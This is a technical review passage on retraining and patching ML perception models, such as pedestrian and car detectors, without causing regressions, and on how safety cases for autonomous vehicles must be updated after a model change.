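loss = cross-entropy + λ × w × (α + β × r) × d

The team could set w from the hazard analysis or from how severe a miss would be. Yan and colleagues varied only α and β in their experiments. Ghiani and colleagues measured losses on malware, the class that matters most, but their penalty applies equally to malware and harmless apps.

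*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* tests something close to a group weight for updates that add new classes, which tend to shrink the margins of the old ones. During training, the method adds a constant to the logits of all the new classes, so the correct class for an old-class image has to outscore them by a wider margin. Removing the constant after training leaves the old classes with a larger margin. The method also distils from both the old model and an ordinarily trained new one.

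The researchers doubled the number of ImageNet classes from 500 to 1,000. Compared with ordinary training, their method cut the negative flip rate (NFR) from 9.15% to 6.09%, and ELODI cut it to 7.61%. Error on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%, while error on all classes stayed at about 32.8%. Since half of the test images belong to new classes, error on those must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. Training can therefore protect a chosen group, but here it made results worse for another group, which the average error did not show.

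A slice weight would carry the same risk, as well as that of memorisation. If the training set has only a few wheelchair users, a large w mainly preserves the old model's scores on those particular photos. The proof in the RCAT paper gives some idea of how much data a slice needs. It applies to training that must keep the error on images the old model got right below a limit, and it bounds how far the error on new images can exceed that limit. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images the old model got right. If the same argument holds for a limit on each slice, the bound would be ten times as large for a slice with 2,000 such images as for a set with 200,000.

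### Inheriting the old model's habits

Distillation works poorly without the base weight α, but α preserves the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. This matters most on the slice the team wants to fix. Suppose the old detector gave a pedestrian at night a score of 0.20. Cross-entropy pushes the score towards 1, while the distillation penalty, with a weight of 1, pulls it back towards 0.20. If the detector could set this score independently of all others, the score would settle at about 0.33. A team can avoid this by setting α to zero for the weak slice or by taking the base term from a different teacher, as RCAT does.

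Shortcuts are harder to deal with. If the old detector relied on zebra crossings to find some wheelchair users, its scores are higher near a crossing, and training a new model to match those scores encourages it to rely on crossings too. Distillation would then preserve detection of the wheelchair users in the test set, most of whom are near crossings, but also pass on the flaw that endangers those who aren't. A low NFR can't reveal this, since a perfect copy of the old model would have an NFR of zero. Painting the crossings out of the images and comparing the two models' scores can reveal it.

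## Can a weakness be patched without disturbing the rest?

Focal distillation resists every change from the old model, including the ones a team wants. Model patching instead changes a trained model to remove a known weakness while trying to preserve its other behaviour. Researchers also call this repair or editing, and the methods have little in common. Some retrain the whole model on altered images, while others average old and new weights, adjust a few hundred weights, or compute the smallest change that gives the right answer on a list of inputs.

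### Retraining on generated images

*Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called CAMEL for classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which landbirds mostly appear against land and waterbirds mostly against water. CAMEL first trains an image generator to turn a landbird on land into a landbird on water and back, and does the same for waterbirds. It then trains a classifier with a penalty for giving different answers to different versions of the same bird. For each kind of bird, the training loss counts only the background on which the classifier is doing worse. This classifier starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, not from the faulty classifier, despite the word "patching" in the title.

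| Slice | Standard training | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.9% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 75.1% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.7% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.0% | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| All test images | 86.3% | 89.4% | 90.9% |

CAMEL raised accuracy on the two weak slices by 15 and 17 points and lowered it on the two strong ones by 8 and 5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often each combination of bird and background occurs. If 95% of landbirds appear on land, accuracy on landbirds falls from 97.7% to 90.8%. The pattern was similar in celebrity photos, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 83.5% on blond men and fell from 98.1% to 91.1% on blonde women. In an experiment with handwritten digits, all four slices improved to about 98%, but standard training had reached only 71% to 87% on them, so there was less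 accuracy to lose.

Goel and colleagues also tested CAMEL on skin photos. Coloured bandages appear in about half of the photos of harmless lesions and in none of the cancers, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means "harmless". CAMEL raised accuracy on cancers from 65.6% to 78.9%, but the AUC stayed at about 0.925, so the classifier was no better at ranking cancers above harmless lesions. Much of the gain may be equivalent to lowering the cut-off for calling a lesion cancer, which would also flag more harmless lesions.

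In *RealPatch*, Romiti, Inskip and colleagues used real images instead of generated ones. Their method pairs each photo with the most similar one that differs in the misleading attribute, for example a woman with a man in the same pose, and trains the classifier to answer consistently within each pair. The label was hair colour, which most pairs shared, but the others pushed the classifier towards a wrong answer.

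In a rerun of CAMEL on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst slice averaged 76.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with the 89.1% Goel and colleagues had reported. RealPatch reached 84.4% on the worst slice, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Accuracy on the best slice, calculated by adding the reported gap between the best and worst slices, was 99.5% with standard training and 88.9% with RealPatch, so at least one slice lost more than ten points.

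SafeFix, a method from Xu and colleagues, edits training photos to show a rare attribute, checks the edits with a vision-language model, and retrains on the enlarged set. In one test, they added 100 such images to 10,400 photos of ten kinds of object. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% on fabric textures. The smallest slices that fit these percentages have 103 and 41 images, so the gains may be only five more pink objects and four more fabric ones classified correctly. A different random seed could easily cause changes that small.

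Xu and colleagues report that accuracy didn't change on a slice they didn't target, objects in front of rocks. The number of rare slices that score below average also fell, from 13 to 7 on the objects and from 10 to 4 on celebrity photos, which they take as evidence that the repair adds no new faults. But this count leaves out common slices, and it doesn't show whether any of the remaining weak slices are new. In one of their own experiments, a model with no particular weakness on red hair lost 0.8 points of accuracy on red-haired people when they added red-haired people to its training set.

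Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested whether the slices found by their search method, GH-ESD, help with repair. They took a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, and fine-tuned it on the photos that contain bicycles. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 28.6. It reached 33.6 when they gave more weight to photos with bicycles partly hidden by a person. The main results don't include scores for other kinds of object or a separate score for partly hidden bicycles. Fine-tuning a detector only on bicycle photos often makes it worse at detecting other things, so a team would most need the missing results.

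### Averaging the weights

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that fine-tunes a model on the weak task and then averages its weights with the original ones. Schumann and colleagues later did the same with text classifiers. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues applied PAINT to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, on nine tasks where CLIP did badly, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. PAINT raised accuracy on these tasks by 15 to 60 points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

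ImageNet stands in for everything the patch should leave unchanged, which makes it a demanding test on average but a weak one for individual slices. One percentage point of accuracy is 500 validation images, as many as ten classes contain, so a small overall drop can hide a large loss on one slice. A team can guard against this by scoring each mixture on the slices it wants to protect, as in Schumann and colleagues' method.

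Ilharco and colleagues found that stopping fine-tuning early, or penalising movement away from the old weights, gave the same trade-offs between the two tasks as averaging, but these methods needed another training run for each new trade-off.

They also patched the nine tasks one after another. With a smaller version of CLIP, plain fine-tuning left the model 4.6 points worse than before any patching, measured as the average of its accuracy on ImageNet and on the patched tasks. Averaging the weights after each task left it 11 points better. Some forgetting remained, and patching all nine tasks together worked better than patching them in sequence.

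Patching also changed accuracy on classes and datasets it did not target. When Ilharco and colleagues split each dataset's classes in half and patched on only one half, accuracy on the other half rose in all nine datasets, by up to 19 points. Patching on one dataset raised accuracy on a related one in seven of eight pairs. In the eighth pair, patching on one collection of satellite photos lowered accuracy on another by 1.3 points. The method does not ensure that these side effects are improvements.

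### Changing only the weights that seem responsible

Local repair tries to limit regressions by adjusting few weights. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) uses the training history to choose them. It compares the model before and after its last pass through the training data to find images whose predictions went from right to wrong and those whose predictions went from wrong to right. It then looks for weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the newly wrong images, leaving out those that strongly affect the newly right ones.

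A search procedure then tries many values for the chosen weights at once and moves each attempt towards the best ones found so far. Its score rewards correcting failures and, separately, keeping sampled successes correct. The other weights stay fixed.

Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with retraining on the same extra images and with an earlier tool, Arachne, which picks weights to change only by their effect on failures. One test used a network with 80.9% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos. When any repair counted, retraining was clearly the better choice, fixing about 690 errors and making about 410 new ones, while NeuRecover fixed about 320 and made about 330.

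They expected local repair to do better on a single kind of failure, so they chose cats that the network mistook for dogs. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Misclassified cats fixed, of 339 | Successes broken, of 8,088 | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.3 points |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.0 points |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +1.2 points |

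NeuRecover caused a tenth as many regressions as retraining, but it corrected only 16 cat images. That is about 2.5 regressions per corrected cat image, close to Arachne's 2.7, so NeuRecover caused few regressions largely because it made a small change. Retraining caused almost seven regressions per corrected cat image, though it also corrected more than 400 errors on images of other things.

The images that Arachne newly misclassified were mainly dogs. Arachne changes weights next to the network's output, which can simply make the network answer "cat" more often. Retraining caused new errors across many classes, and it could fix many images in a class while breaking many others in the same class. Tokui and colleagues argue that such new errors are a burden in safety work even when accuracy rises, because engineers have to review each one.

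*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods, including NeuRecover, under the same conditions. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model fixed the most errors. All the methods worked less well on larger models. No method achieved the best repairs and higher accuracy while also preserving robustness, fairness and the old model's correct predictions. The paper cites interviews in which engineers said they don't use such tools, partly because they fear these side effects and partly because some papers had tuned or tested their repairs on the wrong data.

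### A repair that broke nothing

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Fujitsu to repair a network locally without causing regressions, in work first published in 2023. The network sorted photos of cars into seven classes, using 10,186 photos the company had collected with security uses in mind. The team wanted to fix two weak slices, partly hidden cars and cars seen from the front or back. It also tried a third case, in which front and back views were rare during training and became common later.

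Nobody had recorded the training history, so the team used a simplified version of NeuRecover that selects weights with a strong effect on failures and a weak effect on successes. The team tried 66 configurations by hand and ran each ten times. The settings included how many weights the search could change, how many successes it checked and how heavily it penalised turning a success into a failure. Under the strictest setting, a candidate repair scored zero if it made the model fail on even one of the checked photos.

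"No regression" had two meanings. The looser one was that overall accuracy must not fall, and the team achieved this in all three cases. The stricter one was that no photo in the repaired slice may go from right to wrong. The team achieved this for front and back views, both in the ordinary case and after the data shift, but not for partly hidden cars. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that hidden cars were harder because cars can be hidden in so many ways.

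But the repairs did very little. Overall accuracy rose slightly for front and back views and even less after the shift. When the team required no regressions on both the training and the test photos, which an unmodified model would also achieve, the search repaired one photo or none and sometimes left the weights almost unchanged. Among the failures it could fix, the search favoured easy ones because its score counted every repaired photo equally.

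The repaired model broke more of the photos it had originally gotten right when the search checked 1,000 of them instead of 500. The score depended on the share of checked photos that stayed right, so with twice as many photos, each broken one lowered the score half as much. A team that checks more photos therefore has to raise the penalty for broken ones too, or reject any repair that breaks a checked photo.

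Neither definition protects each of the other slices individually. If overall accuracy doesn't fall, the rest of the photos can't have lost more than the repaired slice gained, which was little. But the model could still get ten more side views wrong while getting ten more photos right in another slice. The result also covers only the photos in the test set. The paper presents the cases with the fewest regressions on those photos, and with 66 settings to choose from, the best result is probably partly luck. Even without that selection, zero breaks among 100 photos would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. Nakagawa and colleagues agree that a repair can't guarantee anything about unseen data, but think it is still useful to show a customer that the repair didn't break known cases.

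### Rewriting a rule

Sometimes engineers know what the model should do differently. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) wanted an ImageNet classifier to treat snowy roads like ordinary ones. Each layer of a network turns one internal pattern into another. Their method changes a single layer as little as possible so that the pattern for "snowy road" produces the output that the layer originally gave for "road".

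One study edited a classifier using a single example, a photo of a police van with the road replaced by snow. After the edit, the classifier made fewer errors on several other kinds of vehicle in real snow. Fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. In a second test, sticking a note with the word "iPod" on an object made a version of CLIP classify it as an iPod. Editing the model to treat the word as a blank area fixed every such error in the test. Fine-tuning fixed many of them too, but depending on the settings, it either made the model associate the word with the object in the example or made it worse at recognising real iPods.

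Santurkar and colleagues looked for side effects in the 246 ImageNet test photos that contain snow, because an edit to snow could affect any class that depends on it, such as "ski". Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a net loss of three photos. If the edit broke only those three, the true rate of breakage could still be as high as 3.4%. That is a small loss in exchange for recognizing vehicles in snow, but it doesn't show that the edit is harmless. Other repairs can be tested in the same way. For example, a team that has made its detector ignore glare should test the slices in which glare was useful.

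### Guarantees on listed inputs

Other methods can prove that a repair meets its requirements. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) starts from a list of inputs and their required outputs. It uses two copies of the network's weights, one to determine which units switch on and one to calculate the values that pass through them. Changing one layer in the second copy changes the output linearly, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality. A standard solver then finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies them all, or proves that none exists. The method can also cover every point on a line or flat plane between inputs, because checking a finite number of points on it is enough.

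One test applied provable repair to an image classifier that failed in fog. With 100 lines as the specification and changes to one layer, accuracy on other foggy images rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy on images the repair should have left alone fell by 5.9 points. Changing an earlier layer instead gave a smaller gain (42.9 points) and a smaller loss (2.4 points). Fine-tuning results varied widely with the settings. One group of settings gained 37.7 points and lost 31.4, while another gained 60.0 and lost 3.2. The second run gained more on foggy images than either provable repair, and its loss fell between theirs, but it came with no guarantee.

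The best result came from a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The method repaired ten two-dimensional regions of unsafe inputs and also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other unsafe points. It broke none of 5,466 points that the network had handled correctly, while fine-tuning broke 650. But this network has only five inputs and 13,350 weights, and even at that size the method could only repair whole regions of up to two dimensions. Such regions take up no volume in a five-dimensional space. Images have thousands or millions of dimensions, so a proof over two-dimensional regions would cover a far smaller part of what a camera can record.

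Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, report better coverage for a different goal, giving the same answer to people who differ only in an attribute such as sex. Their repairs extended to up to 93% of the entire input space. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a classifier could give such people the same wrong answer.

### Few changed weights, many changed outputs

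A small change to the weights can change a model's behaviour widely, contrary to the assumption behind local repair. For example, a detector's bias is only one weight out of millions, but the detector adds it to the logit of every candidate box, so changing it affects every slice. Suppose a pedestrian at night scores 0.25 and the threshold is 0.30. Raising the bias by 0.5 lifts the score to 0.35, and the detector reports the pedestrian. It also lifts every other box that scored between 0.21 and 0.30 over the threshold, including posts and signs in daylight.

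The number of changed weights is a poor guide to the number of changed answers. Yan and colleagues trained a second network from scratch with focal distillation, and its negative flip rate was only 2.35%. NeuRecover kept most weights fixed but, in the general repair on CIFAR-10, broke its predictions on about 3.3% of all test images. The comparison is rough because the datasets and networks differ.

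*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formally defines repair as the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make every input in a given set produce an allowed output. Keeping k small is meant to preserve the rest of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. But this definition also sets no condition on inputs outside the set, so a patch that meets it may change the output for any of them. Even without such a condition, the problem is hard because solving it means finding a patch and then proving that it works for every input in the set.

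Some methods restrict the affected inputs instead. REASSURE, one of the tools that You and colleagues tested, adds a small patch network for the region around each failing input in which the original network behaves linearly. In a large network such a region is tiny, so the patch would leave almost all other inputs unaffected, but it would also do little for other images of pedestrians in the dark. A useful fix has to change the model's output on inputs beyond the failures chosen for repair. Unless the model can distinguish those inputs from the ones it already handles, the fix will affect both.

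A team can strictly guarantee that a patch leaves other cases unchanged if something other than the model can tell the weak cases from the rest. Suppose a car uses a light sensor to switch to the retrained detector after dark and back to the old one by day. Every daytime output then stays the same, whatever the retraining changed. The car has to store two detectors, and a pedestrian's box may jump or vanish at dusk when they switch. Wheelchair users at night still get the new detector, so the team has to test its performance on them as carefully as before. The approach also needs a condition that a sensor can recognise reliably, which rules out slices such as partly hidden pedestrians.

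## What must a safety case redo when the model changes?

When a team installs a retrained detector, the existing safety case still describes the old one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Part of that argument would hold for any detector, but many of the test results come from one particular set of weights.

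Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, context and the argument that connects them. For a pedestrian detector, the top requirement might be that the car doesn't hit people it could have avoided. The argument breaks this requirement into narrower claims, such as that the detector finds enough pedestrians at night, until a test result can support each one. The context includes any assumptions and the speeds and weather for which the claims hold. Engineers often draw this as a tree, with the requirement at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

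### Where a safety case depends on one version of the model

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a small system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The system is limited to an otherwise empty rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the monitor, rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as cones.

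Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components that produces 34 pieces of documentation. Some of these, such as the hazard analysis, don't depend on the detector's weights. But the confidence threshold of 0.448 does, because they chose it from this detector's scores on 27,843 validation images to keep false alarms below one per 1,000 images. On the final test images the detector still raised about two per 1,000, so the claim about false alarms holds only with the monitor switched on.

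The monitor also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927 in 92,592 images, or from 0.18% to 3.2%. The system still passed because the limit was 7%. However, 92% of the added misses were images of one simulated figure, a male construction worker. The training images contained no construction workers, and an earlier test on two other figures had shown only 20 added misses. A team that retrains the detector or changes its training images therefore has to test the detector and monitor together on every slice.

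Another requirement is that, in 99% of five-frame video sequences, the system must miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. The published results use a looser limit that allows 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%. With the monitor on, 2.3% failed, which meets the looser limit but not the written one. The detector alone failed on 0.13%, which meets both. If the test software had read its limit from the requirement, it would have caught the mismatch.

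### Working through the night update

Change impact analysis identifies which claims and evidence in a safety case a change has made invalid. Kelly and McDermid divide it into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers mark every piece of evidence or context that the change calls into question, then follow the argument tree upwards to the claims that rely on it. The marking is deliberately pessimistic, and an engineer then decides which of the marked claims the change really affects. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong decision can hide a consequence of the change.

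In the recovery phase, the team starts from the highest damaged claim and works down. It can look for new evidence, weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions or change the design. Each repair can damage another part of the argument, so the team has to check every repair in the same way.

Suppose the safety case for the pedestrian detector requires at least 75% recall on every slice, and the car drives more slowly at night because the old detector performed poorly in the dark.

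| Claim | Evidence from the old model | After the night update |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at night is at least 75% | 80% | Stronger, at 90% |
| Recall in rain is at least 75% | 90% | Holds at 88%, with a smaller margin |
| Recall on wheelchair users is at least 75% | 85% | Reopened, at 75% |
| Recall in ordinary daylight is at least 75% | 96% | Holds at 96%, but 150 people are newly missed |
| False alarms stay below the limit at a threshold of 0.30 | Old model's scores | Needs a new measurement |
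| Detections survive small alterations to the image | Old model's robustness tests | Needs a new test |
| The monitor rejects unfamiliar images without hiding people | Tested with the old model and old training images | Needs a new test |
| The tracker bridges short gaps in detection | Old model's misses were brief | Needs new video tests |
| Camera and radar rarely miss the same person | Old model's misses compared with the radar's | Needs a new comparison |

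The evidence no longer supports the wheelchair claim, although nobody has shown the claim to be false. The new score of 75 detections out of 100 equals the minimum, but it is compatible with a true recall of 67%, using a one-sided 95% limit. The old score of 85 ruled out anything below about 78%. The team can't solve this by restricting the operating conditions, because a car can't avoid streets where someone might be using a wheelchair. It needs a better detector, or more test data if it believes the true recall is higher.

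The rain result illustrates what Kelly and McDermid call a safety margin, which they compare to a car's crumple zone. The drop uses up two points of the margin but doesn't affect the claims above it. The team should still record the new figure, or the next impact analysis will start from the old margin.

The night claim is stronger only under the conditions it already covered. If the team removes the lower night-time speed limit, it changes the context, which under Kelly and McDermid's rules challenges every claim made within that context. Braking distances grow with speed, so a detection that came early enough at the old speed may now come too late. Detecting wheelchair users at night also matters more than before.

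An impact analysis can reopen only claims that the safety case already makes. Borg and colleagues limited their requirement to upright pedestrians. A safety case of that form makes no claim about wheelchair users, so the analysis would miss a drop in performance on them. Their operating conditions also exclude darkness, and their automatic data checks compare the colours of new images with those of the existing set. Night images would probably fail that check, which would usefully alert the team that it is extending the system's operating conditions as well as retraining a model.

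### The same score with different consequences

The last two rows of the table concern software that combines many detections. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame and keeps its track for a while when the detector misses it. Whether this works depends on both the number of misses and how they are spread across frames.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) work this out in *The missing link* for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their LiDAR detector processes ten frames a second. The tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row, and five more frames without braking can be enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

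In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames would be about 1 in 1.7 million. A retrained detector could also miss 5.2% of frames, but only because it never recognises certain unusual vehicles that make up 5.2% of the total. The chance of 14 or more misses would then rise to 5.2%, even though the miss rate per frame is the same. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is reasonable for typical cars but wrong for unusual ones, where one miss probably means the detector will miss every later frame too.

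Sensor fusion, which combines the camera with radar or LiDAR, has the same weakness. Suppose the camera misses 4% of pedestrians and the radar misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the same 0.2% of pedestrians. If retraining moves half of the camera's misses onto pedestrians the radar also misses, that overlap rises to 2%, ten times as many, although neither sensor's own miss rate has changed. The team has to rerun the comparison between the new camera detector and the radar to find this.

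### Does retraining reopen everything?

For ordinary software, impact analysis saves work. If a programmer changes the code that draws the speedometer, engineers can trace which other code uses it and avoid rerunning the brake tests. They can't isolate the effects of retraining this way within a model, because the same weights handle every input. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". In the character-reading experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, accuracy collapsed on "Z" although only the labels of other characters had changed.

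A strict analysis would therefore mark every piece of evidence that came from running the old detector. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly says that changes to learned components will almost certainly need extra verification, including a check that no unintended behaviour has appeared, though it assumes that conventional procedures are enough for changes to ordinary components.

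The parts of a safety case that don't depend on the detector's output can still hold after retraining, because retraining doesn't alter the brakes, the hazard analysis or the share of wheelchair users on the street. Researchers disagree about how to handle the rest without repeating years of work for each release. They propose regenerating all the evidence automatically, basing the safety argument on a trusted update process, or writing contracts that any new detector must meet.

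#### Rerunning the evidence

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) notes that impact analysis has traditionally been manual and proposes highlighting some effects of a change automatically. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues automate more of the process for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. They turn each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula and attach tags such as "braking distance". After a change, a database query finds the evidence that might be affected, and software re-evaluates it.

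If all the evidence is still valid, the team updates the stored figures and closes the task. If some is no longer valid, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits, as when a team replaces a detector with a model that labels every pixel, people have to rework its structure. The night update is an example of the second case, because the wheelchair claim still makes sense but the evidence for it is no longer valid.

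Writing the evidence as formulas also makes it clear which claims a new model can't affect. One of the factory claims is that a false alarm is not a safety problem, because any vehicle behind keeps enough distance to stop. If that assumption is true, the claim holds however many false alarms a retrained model raises. A carmaker couldn't rely on the assumption on a public road, and Borg and colleagues rate unnecessary emergency braking as potentially fatal.

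Rerunning every test is practical when the tests are scripted. Borg and colleagues generate all their images and driving scenarios by script, so repeating them for a new detector takes mainly computing time. The order matters because a new detector needs a new threshold, which changes the slice results, and these change the video results and then the simulated drives. Kelly and McDermid warn that a tree of claims doesn't record such dependencies between pieces of evidence. A team that reran only the slice tests and then adjusted the threshold would have results for a configuration it never released.

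A full rerun also checks only what the old tests cover. None of the simulated pedestrians in SMIRK is seated, so a detector that missed every wheelchair user could pass every SMIRK test. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but report no trial on a sequence of real updates, so how much work the method saves is unknown. Some evidence, such as millions of kilometres driven with the old model, can't be rerun, and how much of it still counts is a separate statistical question.

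#### Trusting the process

A team might instead argue that its update process reliably produces safe models, so each new model needs only light testing. This argument works in ordinary manufacturing, where a factory tests samples of a product and trusts the rest. It is harder to apply to retraining, which produces few models, each of which goes into every car.

If 59 updates in a row caused no unacceptable regression, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its updates do. With monthly releases, that would take almost five years, and the process would have to stay the same throughout. The tests would also have to be good enough to catch unacceptable regressions. Training with a new seed can change a slice score by several points, so even an unchanged process doesn't guarantee that the next model will be acceptable.

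Process arguments are more convincing for things the team controls directly, such as keeping test images out of the training data or being able to reinstall the old version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides the argument this way in a template for systems that change continually, with a deductive argument for the controls on updates and rollback and a comparison between versions for the claim that the new one is as safe as the old. The evidence includes regression results, with timestamps and links to earlier versions.

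In the pedestrian example, the comparison would fail on wheelchair users, as it should. The comparison supplements the 75% minimum for each slice but can't replace it.

#### Contracts at the interface

A performance contract states what the rest of the car needs from the detector, regardless of which detector is used. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that still meets its contract may need only local checks, while one that changes the boundary between components may invalidate several downstream claims.

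Salay and colleagues built a safety case whose claims depend on the task, such as finding the vehicles around the car, and not on the model that performs it. For each hazard and each kind of scene, the safety case needs an upper limit on how often the detector makes the dangerous error. After retraining the detector, the team measures these error rates again on the same test sets, and software recalculates every claim that depends on them.

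In their example, crowded scenes make up only about 4% of driving but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 4.5% of crowded frames, slightly less often than in ordinary ones. But they had only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones. After allowing for sampling error, the upper limit on the miss rate was 11.0% for crowded scenes and 6.7% for ordinary ones. Collecting more crowded frames would probably lower the calculated risk for crowded scenes more than a better detector would.

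In the same calculation, an update that raised the 6.7% limit for ordinary scenes by two percentage points would make 14 misses in 55 frames about 17 times as likely. A two-point tolerance that seems modest in a table of recall figures could therefore be far too loose for this hazard.

A contract covers only the requirements written into it. The detector that never recognises certain vehicles would still meet a limit on the miss rate per frame. A better contract would limit how often the detector loses the same object for several frames in a row, as Borg and colleagues' rule for five-frame sequences does. The fusion software would need a limit on people missed by both sensors, and the monitor would need a limit on how many true detections it rejects. When Waymo changed its prediction method in 2025, the features that relied on the predictions failed at stopped school buses. A contract would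 have had to list that situation to cover the failure.

Contracts can also fail when the car's behaviour depends on the detector's weaknesses. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that avoids busy roads because its detector does badly there. The safety case then assumes that the car rarely meets crowds, which becomes false if an improved detector lets it use those roads. Lifting the night speed limit after the night fix has a similar effect.

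These approaches work best together. A contract determines what to measure, and automated tests measure it for every new model. Arguments about the process cover what tests can't show, such as whether the test images stayed secret. Developers must still repeat every test that runs the detector, so this combination saves work only through automation and by reusing the parts of the argument that stay fixed.

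### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but not well enough, for example when its detector overlooks someone. Borg and colleagues describe its process as a loop in which the team identifies risks, tests known dangerous scenarios and searches for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, the team modifies the system, updates the requirements and repeats the loop. A retrained detector is such a modification, so it goes back to the start of the loop before release. Cheng and colleagues cite an appendix of the standard to support treating safety work on machine learning as continuous.

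ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific. It covers the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by the shortcomings and errors of AI components, including their interactions with components outside the vehicle (ISO, 2024). Because this risk concerns the whole vehicle, a rise in the detector's average recall wouldn't be enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

AMLAS gives more detail on the learned component itself. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and a finding in one can send the team back to another. For example, Hawkins and colleagues write that if verification shows that the model fails a requirement under some conditions, the team may have to revisit the training, the data or even the requirement. For the wheelchair drop, the team would check whether the training set has too few wheelchair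 users before retraining with another seed.

The scoping stage is the part most likely to remain valid after an update, because its requirements are meant to be independent of any particular model or metric. But it also accounts for backup systems and the people who supervise the model. If those people have learned which errors the old model makes, the update can weaken this stage too.

Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448 and AMLAS both give high-level guidance and leave the details to each project. Neither specifies how much evidence is enough, so a team that follows every step must still decide, for example, how many wheelchair users to include in its tests. Whether a regulator must approve the update before release is a separate legal question.

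### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes that a safety case should keep changing while a system is in use. It would connect measurements from operation to particular claims, so that a bad measurement prompts a change to the argument. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list updates to machine learning models among the changes that make such monitoring especially important for autonomous systems.

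Denney and Pai (2024), two of the original researchers, write in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* that this approach can show which parts of an argument may have become invalid, but not how much the risk has changed. They try to close this gap with safety indicators, each consisting of a measurement, a limit and the amount of use over which it applies.

Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. Suppose the target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. If 10% of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, the indicator for those conditions is at most one departure per 100,000 such operations.

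An indicator like this is too slow for judging an update, because it would take about 300,000 operations without a departure to show with 95% confidence that the new network meets the limit. Denney and Pai therefore also define indicators for each safeguard, such as how often the system fails to stop using the network when it should. Such failures should be more common than departures, so a worse network would be detected sooner.

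They also warn of "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards because nothing has gone wrong. For example, operators might lift the night speed limit after a few weeks without accidents with the new detector. Such a short period provides little evidence that the higher speed is safe, and the safety case may still assume the lower one.

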